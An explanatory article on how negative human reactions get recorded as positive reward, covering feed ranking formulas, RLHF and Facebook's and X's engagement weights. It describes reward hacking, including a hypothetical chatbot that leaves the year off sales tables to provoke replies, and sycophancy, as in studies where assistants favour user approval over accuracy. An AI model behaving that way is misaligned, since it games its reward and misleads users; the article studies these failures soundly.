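# When negative human feedback is recorded as a positive reward signal

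## How a person's reaction becomes something a machine learns from

Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots all learn partly from the people who use them. Their developers record what users do after seeing a result, a post or an answer, and use the records to decide what the system should produce more of. A feedback signal is any recorded behaviour that a system treats as evidence of how good its output was. Some of these signals begin as objections, when users complain about an output, correct it, argue with it or report it. A system can store an objection as a sign of interest or success, and then learn to repeat what the person objected to.

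Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a firm's 2024 sales figures and gets the figures for 2023. The user replies, "No, that is wrong, I asked for the 2024 sales figures." The company that runs the chatbot logs only "user replied, 11 words". If the company treats replies as a sign that people find the chatbot useful, the correction counts in the chatbot's favour.

### Five stages from reaction to update

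A user's annoyance changes a model through five stages: the person's judgement, the act, the log entry, the label or weight, and the update. Each stage can lose information, usually permanently, because any calculation that uses only the log will treat two reactions with identical log entries the same way.

The judgement covers only what the person noticed. In the example, the table's layout may be good and the currency correct, with only the year wrong. A user who does not know the true figures may accept false ones without complaint, and a user who forgot to type the year may blame the chatbot. So the feedback is incomplete, and sometimes mistaken, before any machine records it.

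The person may then act on the reaction. This user typed a correction, but could have closed the window, rephrased the request, pressed a thumbs-down button or looked the numbers up elsewhere. The correction is the most informative of these acts because it shows the reaction's polarity (whether the reaction is evidence for or against the output), the reason for it and the remedy. A thumbs-down shows only the polarity. Closing the window shows none of the three, because satisfied users close windows too.

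The log entry depends on which fields the developers chose to store. Event type, time and length take little space and are easy to count, and storing less text is also better for privacy. But in this case, these fields leave out nearly everything the user meant. The entry "User replied, 11 words" fits both the user's correction and "Thank you, that is exactly what I needed for the meeting".

Before a system can learn from a logged reaction, someone has to write a rule that turns it into a number. The rule might give 1 to an answer that drew a reply and 0 to one that did not, or add a fixed number of points per reply. It also determines whether the reaction counts for or against the output. A rule that scores every reply as positive makes a polarity error when a reply objects to the output, because the objection raises the score the system learns from. The rule may still be right on average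 if most replies are friendly, which is one reason a developer who looks only at averages may not notice the exceptions.

In the last stage, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that outputs with high scores become more likely. The score that training tries to increase is called the reward. One reward usually covers a whole answer, so it does not separate the wrong year from the good layout. Training also combines the reward with thousands of others, and the resulting change affects everyone who later asks for something similar, not only the user who complained.

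### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user deliberately gives, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a report. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers a judgement, such as a click, a reply or a rephrased request. A user who types a correction is giving an explicit judgement, but if the system stores only the fact that the user replied, it has to infer that judgement, so the correction serves as implicit feedback.

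Recommender systems, the programs that choose films, products or posts for each user, began with explicit feedback. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Researchers used it to train models to predict the rating a user would give. Nobody has to guess whether a rating of 1 is positive or negative, but there are never enough ratings. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) explains that search engine users seldom give explicit feedback because doing so interrupts what they came to do. Those who do give it may also be unrepresentative. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) notes a bias towards more expressive users.

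Implicit feedback solved the shortage of data, because every visit produces some at little cost to the company and no effort to the user. But its meaning is unclear. Decker (2025) points out in *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* that a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a present for somebody else. A user who never interacted with an item may also never have seen it.

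The move from ratings to clicks also changed what models are trained to do. A model trained on ratings predicts a number, but clicks don't supply one, so developers commonly reduce the record to 1 for "interacted" and 0 for "did not", and train the model to rank the items a user touched above the items the user left alone. This scheme can't record that a user interacted with an item and disliked it. According to Li and colleagues, designers typically treat implicit feedback as positive, whereas explicit feedback can be positive or negative. An objection that takes the form of a click or a reply is therefore counted as positive by default.

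Some users know that the system learns from their behavior, so they act to change what it recommends. They skip quickly past a video to get fewer like it, or open a post they barely care about to get more variety. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. It can also make a person's reaction look more negative than it is. A person who skips videos they normally enjoy, because the feed has become repetitive, leaves the same record as a person who dislikes them.

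### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed combines implicit and explicit feedback in one formula. The formula is based on engagement, a count of user activity (clicks, replies, time spent, messages) that the platform uses as a measure of value. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its ranking code, first in March 2023 and again in August 2026. Hutchinson reported the second release in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

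*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes the system around the formula. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each candidate, and the system uses those predictions to score the posts. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

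The score itself is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here k is a kind of action, such as a like, a reply or a report, pₖ is the predicted probability that this viewer will take that action on this post, and wₖ is the weight, the number of points the platform attaches to that action. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds the products and ranks the posts by the total. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Twitter's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0.

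*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through X's updated code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. In an invented example, a quiet post with a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A provocative post with a 10% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.117 = 0.233, so it ranks higher. The score includes the chance of a reply but not what the reply would say, so even a model that predicted furious replies perfectly would give the post full points for them.

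The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the large negative weight for reports does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Because reports are rare, their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the total.

Feeds do count some negative reactions as negative. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed the 2023 release and welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", because it let users teach the feed what they did not want. He also observed that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter kept them outside the code for that reason. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the "not interested" weight moved from −43.2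 in August 2026 to −55.72 a few months later. The negative weight applies only if the user chooses the right button, because typing the same objection as a reply adds to the positive term instead.

### Training from human feedback

Chatbots learned to be polite mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers ask people for judgements and train a model using a reward learned from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then ask people to compare the model's own answers, fit a second model to those comparisons, and use the second model to train the first.

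Comparisons are the preferred raw material because it is much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. An annotator might see the request for the 2024 sales figures with two answers below it, one giving the 2024 table and the other the 2023 table, and choose the first. The reward model, which predicts the reward of a new output, has to assign every answer a number that makes such choices unsurprising. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

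P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

In this formula, x is the request, a and b are the two answers, and r(x, a) is the reward the model assigns to answer a. The left side is the probability that a person who sees both answers will prefer a. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the given power, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If a's reward is 1 higher than b's, the probability is about 73%, and if it is 3 higher, about 95%.

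To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. They do this by maximising the average of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all pairs, where a is the chosen answer and b the rejected one. Training on each pair raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is large when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises above the other's.

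The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A high reward therefore means only that an answer was better than the alternatives people saw, not that it was good. An annotator who dislikes both answers and picks the less bad one still raises that answer's reward.

With the reward model in place, developers train the chatbot itself. In this role it is the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training shifts probability towards answers with high predicted reward. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and the policy can drift into answers that score well only through its mistakes. That is a form of reward hacking: raising the recorded reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

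average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer from the policy, π is the policy under training and π₀ is the model as it was before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the price of moving. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the version that programmers use for a single answer: take the reward and subtract β(log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)), where β does the job of τ. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 of its reward.

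The penalty limits the size of the change but doesn't correct its direction. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a faulty record raises one answer's reward by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, then with τ at 0.5, the odds of that answer against any other rise by a factor of about 7.4. A larger τ would shrink this factor, but the factor would stay above 1.

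RLHF with annotators is a shorter path than the five stages. The annotator's choice is both the act and almost the label, so the data already shows whether the feedback is positive or negative, and nobody has to infer this from a word count. The data doesn't show the reason for the choice or, in a simple either-or comparison, how strong the preference was.

### Learning from users while the model is in service

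Deployment-time learning means updating a model from its interactions with real users while it is in service. The formulas can stay the same, but the feedback now comes from ordinary users who have not been asked to judge anything. An annotator is asked a question, such as "which of these is better?", that gives the answer its meaning. The person who wanted the 2024 sales figures was not answering a question like that. They were writing to the chatbot, not its developers, to get the figures.

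This user also saw only one answer, while the Bradley-Terry formula needs two, so developers have to construct the training signal themselves. They might treat the 2023 table as the rejected answer and the later corrected table as the chosen one. They might score the single answer by the message after it, with −1 for a correction and +1 for thanks, which requires a program that can tell the two apart. Or they might count a conversation that continues as a success, in which case the correction earns the wrong table a reward, just as replies count in a post's favor in a feed.

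Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide some explicit feedback, but few people press them. The rest is implicit, and every method of interpreting it involves guessing whether a reaction was positive or negative, which annotated comparisons don't require. These guesses also affect later data, because the updated model writes the next answers and users' reactions to those answers are used for the next update.

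## What it means to record a reaction with the wrong sign

Both pleased and angry users reply to chatbots, so a developer who wants to score replies has to know which group is more likely to reply. An action is evidence of satisfaction only if satisfied users are more likely to take it than dissatisfied users. If dissatisfied users are more likely to take it, the action is evidence against the output, and a system that adds points for it makes a polarity error.

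### Working out the sign

Suppose 1,000 people get an answer from a chatbot and 800 of them are satisfied. Suppose also that 5% of the satisfied users reply, mostly to say thanks, and 30% of the dissatisfied users reply, mostly to complain. The log holds 40 replies from satisfied users and 60 from dissatisfied ones, so only 40% of the users who replied are satisfied, compared with 80% of all users.

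The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds of satisfaction after the act = odds before × P(act | satisfied) / P(act | dissatisfied)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 6. The act is evidence for the output if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1.

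An act can be evidence against an output even when most of the people who do it are satisfied. Suppose a better answer satisfies 950 of the 1,000 users and the reply rates stay the same. About 48 satisfied and 15 dissatisfied users reply, so a reply lowers the probability that a user is satisfied from 95% to about 76%. The better answer draws about 63 replies and the worse one draws 100, so a system that counts replies in an answer's favor would rank the worse answer higher.

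Now suppose the developer adds a thumbs-down button. Most complaints move to the button, and only 3% of dissatisfied users still type a reply. If 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, the log contains 40 replies from satisfied users and 6 from dissatisfied ones. A user who replies is now 87% likely to be satisfied, compared with 80% of users overall. The polarity of an act therefore depends on both the users and the interface. If either changes, the sign can flip, and a weight that used to be correct may become wrong.

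Developers rarely know these percentages, because the log doesn't record who was satisfied. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate them for Twitter's notifications. They assumed that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value, started from a 0.5 probability that a user valued a notification, and fitted a statistical model to three days of user behaviour. A click lowered that probability to 0.316 in one version of the model and raised it to 0.652 in another.

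Both versions used the same data, but the second allowed for people opening a notification to see what it was before deciding to press "See less often". Without that allowance, clicks look like a sign of dislike because they often accompany presses of the button. The researchers preferred the second version partly because it matched their expectation that every behaviour except opting out of notifications would raise the probability, so the 0.652 is not independent proof that clicks are a good sign.

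Replies scored even higher in that version, at 0.932, although Milli and colleagues also point out that users may reply in anger. The estimate is a reason not to assume that replies are usually negative, but it depends heavily on the "See less often" button. If angry users reply without pressing it, the model is unlikely to count their replies as dislike.

### A model of why people react

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this idea. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less sensibly given what they want. To interpret the choice, a developer has to specify the options and a grounding function, which links each option to something the machine could do. For example, a person can switch a robot off or leave it alone. Switching it off stands for the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone for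 the robot carrying on, so a person who switches it off shows that they preferred it to stop.

The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where C is the set of options, ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and r is the reward that the person attaches to that behaviour. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably people choose what they want: at 0 they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always take the best option. With two answers side by side and β at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models.

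The user who wanted the 2024 sales figures could accept the 2023 table or correct it. Accepting stands for the 2023 table, and correcting for the 2024 table. If the user's reward for the right table is 2 points higher and β is 1, the formula gives an 88% chance of a correction. A learner that knew the size of this gap and at first thought both years equally likely should put 88% on 2024 after seeing the correction.

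A system that rewards replies in effect links the correction to the 2023 table, because that answer drew the reply. The same calculation then assigns a probability of 88% to the wrong year. After three such corrections from users who want the same thing, the learner would assign it a probability of 99.8%.

Interpreting even deliberate feedback requires a model of the person giving it. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-down may come from a demanding user who received a fairly good answer. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

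Behaviour alone cannot determine the model of the person. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Reversing both leaves the actions unchanged. The user who types the correction may want the 2024 figures and be acting sensibly, or may want the 2023 figures and be acting against their own wishes. More observation can't separate these explanations, and preferring the simpler one doesn't help much because they are about equally simple.

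Nobody would believe the second explanation, but ruling it out requires an assumption about people. For Twitter, the equivalent assumption is that users don't press "See less often" on things they value. Developers can usually find a reasonable assumption, but they should state it so that others can check it.

In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), treating people's systematic biases as random mistakes sometimes worked worse than learning nothing from those people. With a correct model of the bias, their behaviour could be more informative than that of perfectly rational people. Likewise, angry replies can be very useful to a system with a correct model of when people send them.

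### Why random error does less harm

Suppose post A draws 10 pleased reactions and no angry ones, while post B draws 4 pleased and 20 angry. Subtracting the angry reactions from the pleased ones gives a net approval of 10 for A and −16 for B. Adding them instead gives 10 for A and 24 for B, so B ranks higher. Facebook once counted its angry reaction in a similar way.

| How the reactions are recorded | Post A | Post B |
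|---|---:|---:|
| Correctly | 10 | −16 |
| 20% reversed at random (average) | 6 | −9.6 |
| 40% reversed at random (average) | 2 | −3.2 |
| All counted as positive | 10 | 24 |

If the system reverses each reaction at random with probability e, a pleased reaction adds (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e on average, and an angry one subtracts the same amount. The average total is the true net approval multiplied by 1 − 2e. This shrinks the scores but keeps their order as long as e is below one half.

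Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the equivalent result for programs that sort items into two classes. If a program's true error rate is R and labels are randomly reversed with probability e, its expected rate of disagreement with those labels is e + R(1 − 2e), so the best program still has the lowest rate. However, finding it takes more data. In the standard guarantee, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², so it is about 2.8 times as large at e = 0.2, and 25 times as large at e = 0.4, as it is with no reversed labels.

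Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found a similar effect in *Provably Robust DPO* for language models trained directly on people's comparisons. Random reversals at rate e multiplied their bound on the model's shortfall by 1/(1 − 2e), and the bound still shrank as the amount of data grew. Their method corrects the training formula for the rate of reversal, so it needs an estimate of that rate.

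More data doesn't correct the plain count. With ten times as many reactions, post A scores 100 and post B scores 240, so B still ranks higher. A low overall error rate doesn't prevent this either. If the feed contains post B and nine posts like A, only 20 of the 114 reactions (about 18%) have the wrong sign, but B still comes first. Random errors at the same rate would, on average, leave B last.

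Yet errors can be harmless even when they aren't random. Diochnos also shows that an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse makes learning no harder statistically, provided that the adversary can reverse labels only on a random subset of fewer than half of the examples and that one of the available programs is exactly right. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under a broad range of conditions, the order of the items can stay the same even when the chance of reversal varies from item to item.

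The plain count is outside these guarantees because it reverses every angry reaction and no pleased ones. Even if the system misrecords only some of the angry reactions, B's average score turns positive once that share passes 40% and overtakes A's at 65%.

The same distinction applies when rewards train a model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied models trained with an unreliable checker, a program that decides whether each answer earns a reward. They define

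J = P(reward | good answer) − P(reward | bad answer)

In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, training eventually removes the bad answers when J is positive, and checking errors only slow the process. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. At zero, the trained model drifts, and below zero, bad answers come to dominate. The researchers then trained a small language model to write Python code while corrupting its rewards by known amounts. Its accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

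Suppose a chatbot earns a reward each time a user replies, and an answer is good if it satisfies the user. J is then the reply rate among satisfied users minus the reply rate among dissatisfied users. In the example with 1,000 users, J is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, so training would favour the bad answers. J is positive exactly when a reply is evidence of satisfaction. The theory was built for programs with right and wrong answers, and a real chatbot's rewards would be less tidy, but the sign matters for the same reason.

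Other experiments support the claim that training can tolerate a lot of error while J stays positive. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker accepted 5% of bad programs and rejected 5% of good ones. The best score was 0.869 with both rates at 30% and 0.781 with both at 50%, where good programs were no more likely to earn a reward than bad ones. Most of these figures come from single runs.

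Averages can still hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with tests that accepted too many faulty programs. The overall results stayed within a preset margin, but close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain predictable tasks.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the training data for reward models. Random swaps in 10% of the pairs lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30%, swapping the pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the same number of the clearest pairs left it largely intact. To judge the harm, a developer therefore needs to know which reactions the system records incorrectly as well as how many.

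### Similar problems with different remedies

Unrepresentative feedback can mislead even if the system records every reaction correctly. Suppose 5% of 800 satisfied users press thumbs-up and 30% of 200 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The developer sees 40 positive and 60 negative ratings and may conclude that most users are unhappy, although 80% are satisfied. The developer can correct for this by adjusting for who responds, for instance by surveying a random sample of users. Changing the sign of the ratings would make correct records wrong.

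When a model is sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, the user's reaction is also recorded with the correct sign. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up was pleased by it, but approval is a poor guide to what the developer wants. The usual example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. They gave one language model different instructions and tested whether it kept to correct answers when a simulated user pushed back. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then used the resulting assistants to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written, and rated the most accurate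 assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

However, the openly sycophantic assistants didn't beat the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain note that the ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants did prefer sycophancy. They rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. High ratings reflected approval in both studies, so neither result involves a polarity error.

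A polarity error is a fault in the record, unlike reward hacking, which is something a trained model does. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to score highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. The game's points were a bad measure of racing, but nobody had misread a human reaction.

A model can exploit a polarity error through reward hacking. A chatbot that earns points when users reply might learn to leave the year off its sales tables, so that users have to write back and ask. The error was in the log before the chatbot learned to do this, and would be there even if the developer never trained on the log.

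The reward can rise despite either problem. Wu reversed half of the training labels and used the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Its scores rose with the number of answers, but scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not meaningfully improve.

### Hard cases

The polarity of a reaction can depend on how much the system records. Suppose that of every 100 users who write "great job", 90 mean it and ten are being sarcastic. If the system logs only the words, it is sensible to count them all as praise, though this produces ten polarity errors. If the log also shows that the user immediately repeated the request, sarcasm is much more likely, and the two together may be evidence against the answer. Each added detail defines a narrower kind of reaction with its own likelihood ratio, so keeping more of the conversation is sometimes enough to correct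 the sign.

A user who enjoys arguing might reply to 60% of the posts they enjoy and 20% of the posts that bore them. For this person, a reply is evidence of enjoyment, with a likelihood ratio of 3, even if every reply is an angry rebuttal. A feed that estimated this ratio separately for each user could correctly score those replies as positive if the score was meant to measure enjoyment. The same positive score would probably have the wrong sign if it was meant to measure the posts' accuracy. Applying this user's ratio to other users could also cause polarity errors for people who argue only when they are upset.

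Someone who shares a post as a warning may reject everything in it and still be glad to have seen it. The share is negative feedback on the post's claims, but it may be positive feedback on the feed's decision to show it. *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets* (2017) describes "hate-linking", in which people share a post to criticise it, often sarcastically. The paper suggests using the time between a post's appearance and its retweet to help separate hostile shares from friendly ones.

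Such shares appear to be a minority. *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?* (2014) concludes that most people retweet to endorse. Few users stated otherwise in their profiles, and about half of those who did worked in the media. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) reports an experiment in which people were willing to share only 4% to 5% of the headlines they thought were false, and some of them wanted to point out how absurd a headline was. Counting shares as positive is therefore a reasonable default, but it may fail badly for the few posts that people share mainly to condemn.

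A correction can also be a sign of commitment. The user who asked again for the 2024 figures could have closed the window, so typing a correction suggests that they still expected the chatbot to get it right. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice" and show how a machine could learn from it. In their robot example, someone who switches the robot off has also decided that a correction would not be enough.

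A company could therefore be right to treat the correction as a sign that this user will return tomorrow. It makes a polarity error only if it rewards the 2023 table. To avoid that, it needs separate scores for the answer and the user's interest in continuing, and the correction should lower the answer's score even if it raises the score for interest.

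## Angry reactions and replies counted as interest

In February 2016 Facebook added five emoji to its "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its engineers counted each of them, including "angry", as five likes in the formula that ranks posts in the news feed. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced the history of these weights in an October 2021 *Washington Post* article, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to US authorities.

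### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook theorized that posts with many emoji reactions kept people on the site. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it sensible to give these reactions more weight than the default "like", because people choose them less often, which makes them a stronger signal. But a rare reaction may only mean that a person felt strongly, whether for or against the post.

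At least one employee saw the problem before the new ranking system went live. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while a story about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes the employee's fear of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts designed to get reactions.

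Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made the confusion worse when he replied publicly, perhaps jokingly, to a user who wanted a "dislike" button that people could use the angry face. In December 2019 a Facebook researcher pointed out that the angry face did the opposite of what a dislike button should do, because it counted four times as much as a like towards showing the person similar posts.

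Facebook cut the value of a reaction from five likes to four in 2018. According to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, this cut applied only to "angry", but internal documents from January 2020 still describe equal weights for all the reactions. Facebook lowered the value to one and a half likes in 2020. That September, it set "angry" to zero and "love" to two likes.

The table applies these weights to two invented posts. Post A is a baby photo with 100 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 2 comments. Post B is a political insult with 30 likes, 30 "angry" reactions and 10 comments. The last two columns add 30 points for each comment, the most a comment could earn under the system Facebook introduced in 2018. They use that value for every period for comparison, although Facebook may have changed it.

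| Weights | A, likes and emoji | B, likes and emoji | A, with comments | B, with comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emoji worth 5 (2017) | 150 | 180 | 210 | 480 |
| Emoji worth 4 (2018) | 140 | 150 | 200 | 450 |
| Emoji worth 1.5 (2020) | 115 | 75 | 175 | 375 |
| "Angry" 0, "love" 2 (September 2020) | 120 | 30 | 180 | 330 |

The insult ranks first on likes and emoji alone until the weight is cut to one and a half. When comments are included, it ranks first in every row, even after the weight of "angry" drops to zero. The real ranking also used predictions and the relationships between users, so these totals show only what the weights contribute.

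### Comments worth up to 30 likes

The high value of comments came from an overhaul in January 2018. Zuckerberg said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that Facebook also had a business reason, since comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. The company began to score "meaningful social interactions" and gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. It then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

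In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new system rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. If all the comments had qualified for 30 points, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost some of it, so Peretti had his own reasons to complain, but Facebook's data scientists took up his point in an internal memo.

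Publishers and political parties noticed what the formula rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and told Facebook the new algorithm was the reason. A polarity error can therefore change what people write as well as how a feed orders it. Many users also said, in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

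The overhaul also slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one internal memo, users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. That is consistent with comments being a good sign that users value a post among friends, but a much worse one under political posts from strangers.

### What Facebook found, and what happened at zero

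In 2019 Facebook's researchers found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions appeared more often on political misinformation, low-quality political news, toxic posts and false health claims than on other posts about politics and health. This is a reason to distrust the reactions, but it doesn't establish whether they are positive or negative, since some people enjoy a false story.

In a report from July 2020, researchers compared reactions to posts about civic matters with what viewers said about the same posts. The more "haha" reactions a post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was also the most common reaction to these posts, and Facebook was adding points for it.

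Merrill and Oremus reported that after the weight of "angry" went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity was unaffected, so giving points for anger had apparently done little to increase it. This doesn't show whether the same was true of comments, which still counted.

Facebook was more reluctant to make changes that it expected to reduce engagement. In the spring of 2020, it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the shares and comments they were likely to get as people reshared them. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other posts, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an internal memo, said the company wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". That measure included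 comments made in arguments, so a change that stopped arguments would have lowered it.

### Did Facebook single out anger?

The *Post*'s headline drew criticism because it could suggest that Facebook had chosen to promote anger. Techdirt objected that the article mentioned only in its first paragraph that all five emoji had the same weight. Nieman Lab (2021) emphasized emoji reactions in general. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole.

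The criticism is right about Facebook's intentions, since the documents describe a company that wanted more reactions of every kind. But weighting all reactions equally is enough to cause a polarity error, because an "angry" reaction then adds as many points as a "love" reaction.

Although "angry" is a rare reaction overall, it is common on political posts. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden studied posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress and found that "angry" was the most popular reaction. Posts about the opposing political side drew especially many comments and angry reactions. The weight given to "angry" could therefore do a lot of harm in political news, even if it did little to family photos.

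### Outrage and replies on X

X has had the same problem with forwarded posts. In September 2024 its owner, Elon Musk, explained why some users were seeing more toxic posts. X treats forwarding a post to friends as one of the strongest signs that a person likes it, because forwarding takes effort. If the person forwarded it in outrage, Musk wrote, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that", as quoted in SCMP's *Musk suggests sharing 'posts of cute puppies'*. He agreed with a user who proposed sharing pictures of puppies to keep a feed from turning toxic, which leaves users to offset the misread signals themselves.

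Replies are the larger problem, because X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether the resulting feed matched what people said they cared about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured participants' values against a standard list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. Participants installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks.

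A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. For each value, the researchers estimated whether posts expressing it were more or less likely to move from the followed accounts into the "For You" feed. They compared the ranking of these estimates with the ranking of each person's own values. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

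| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

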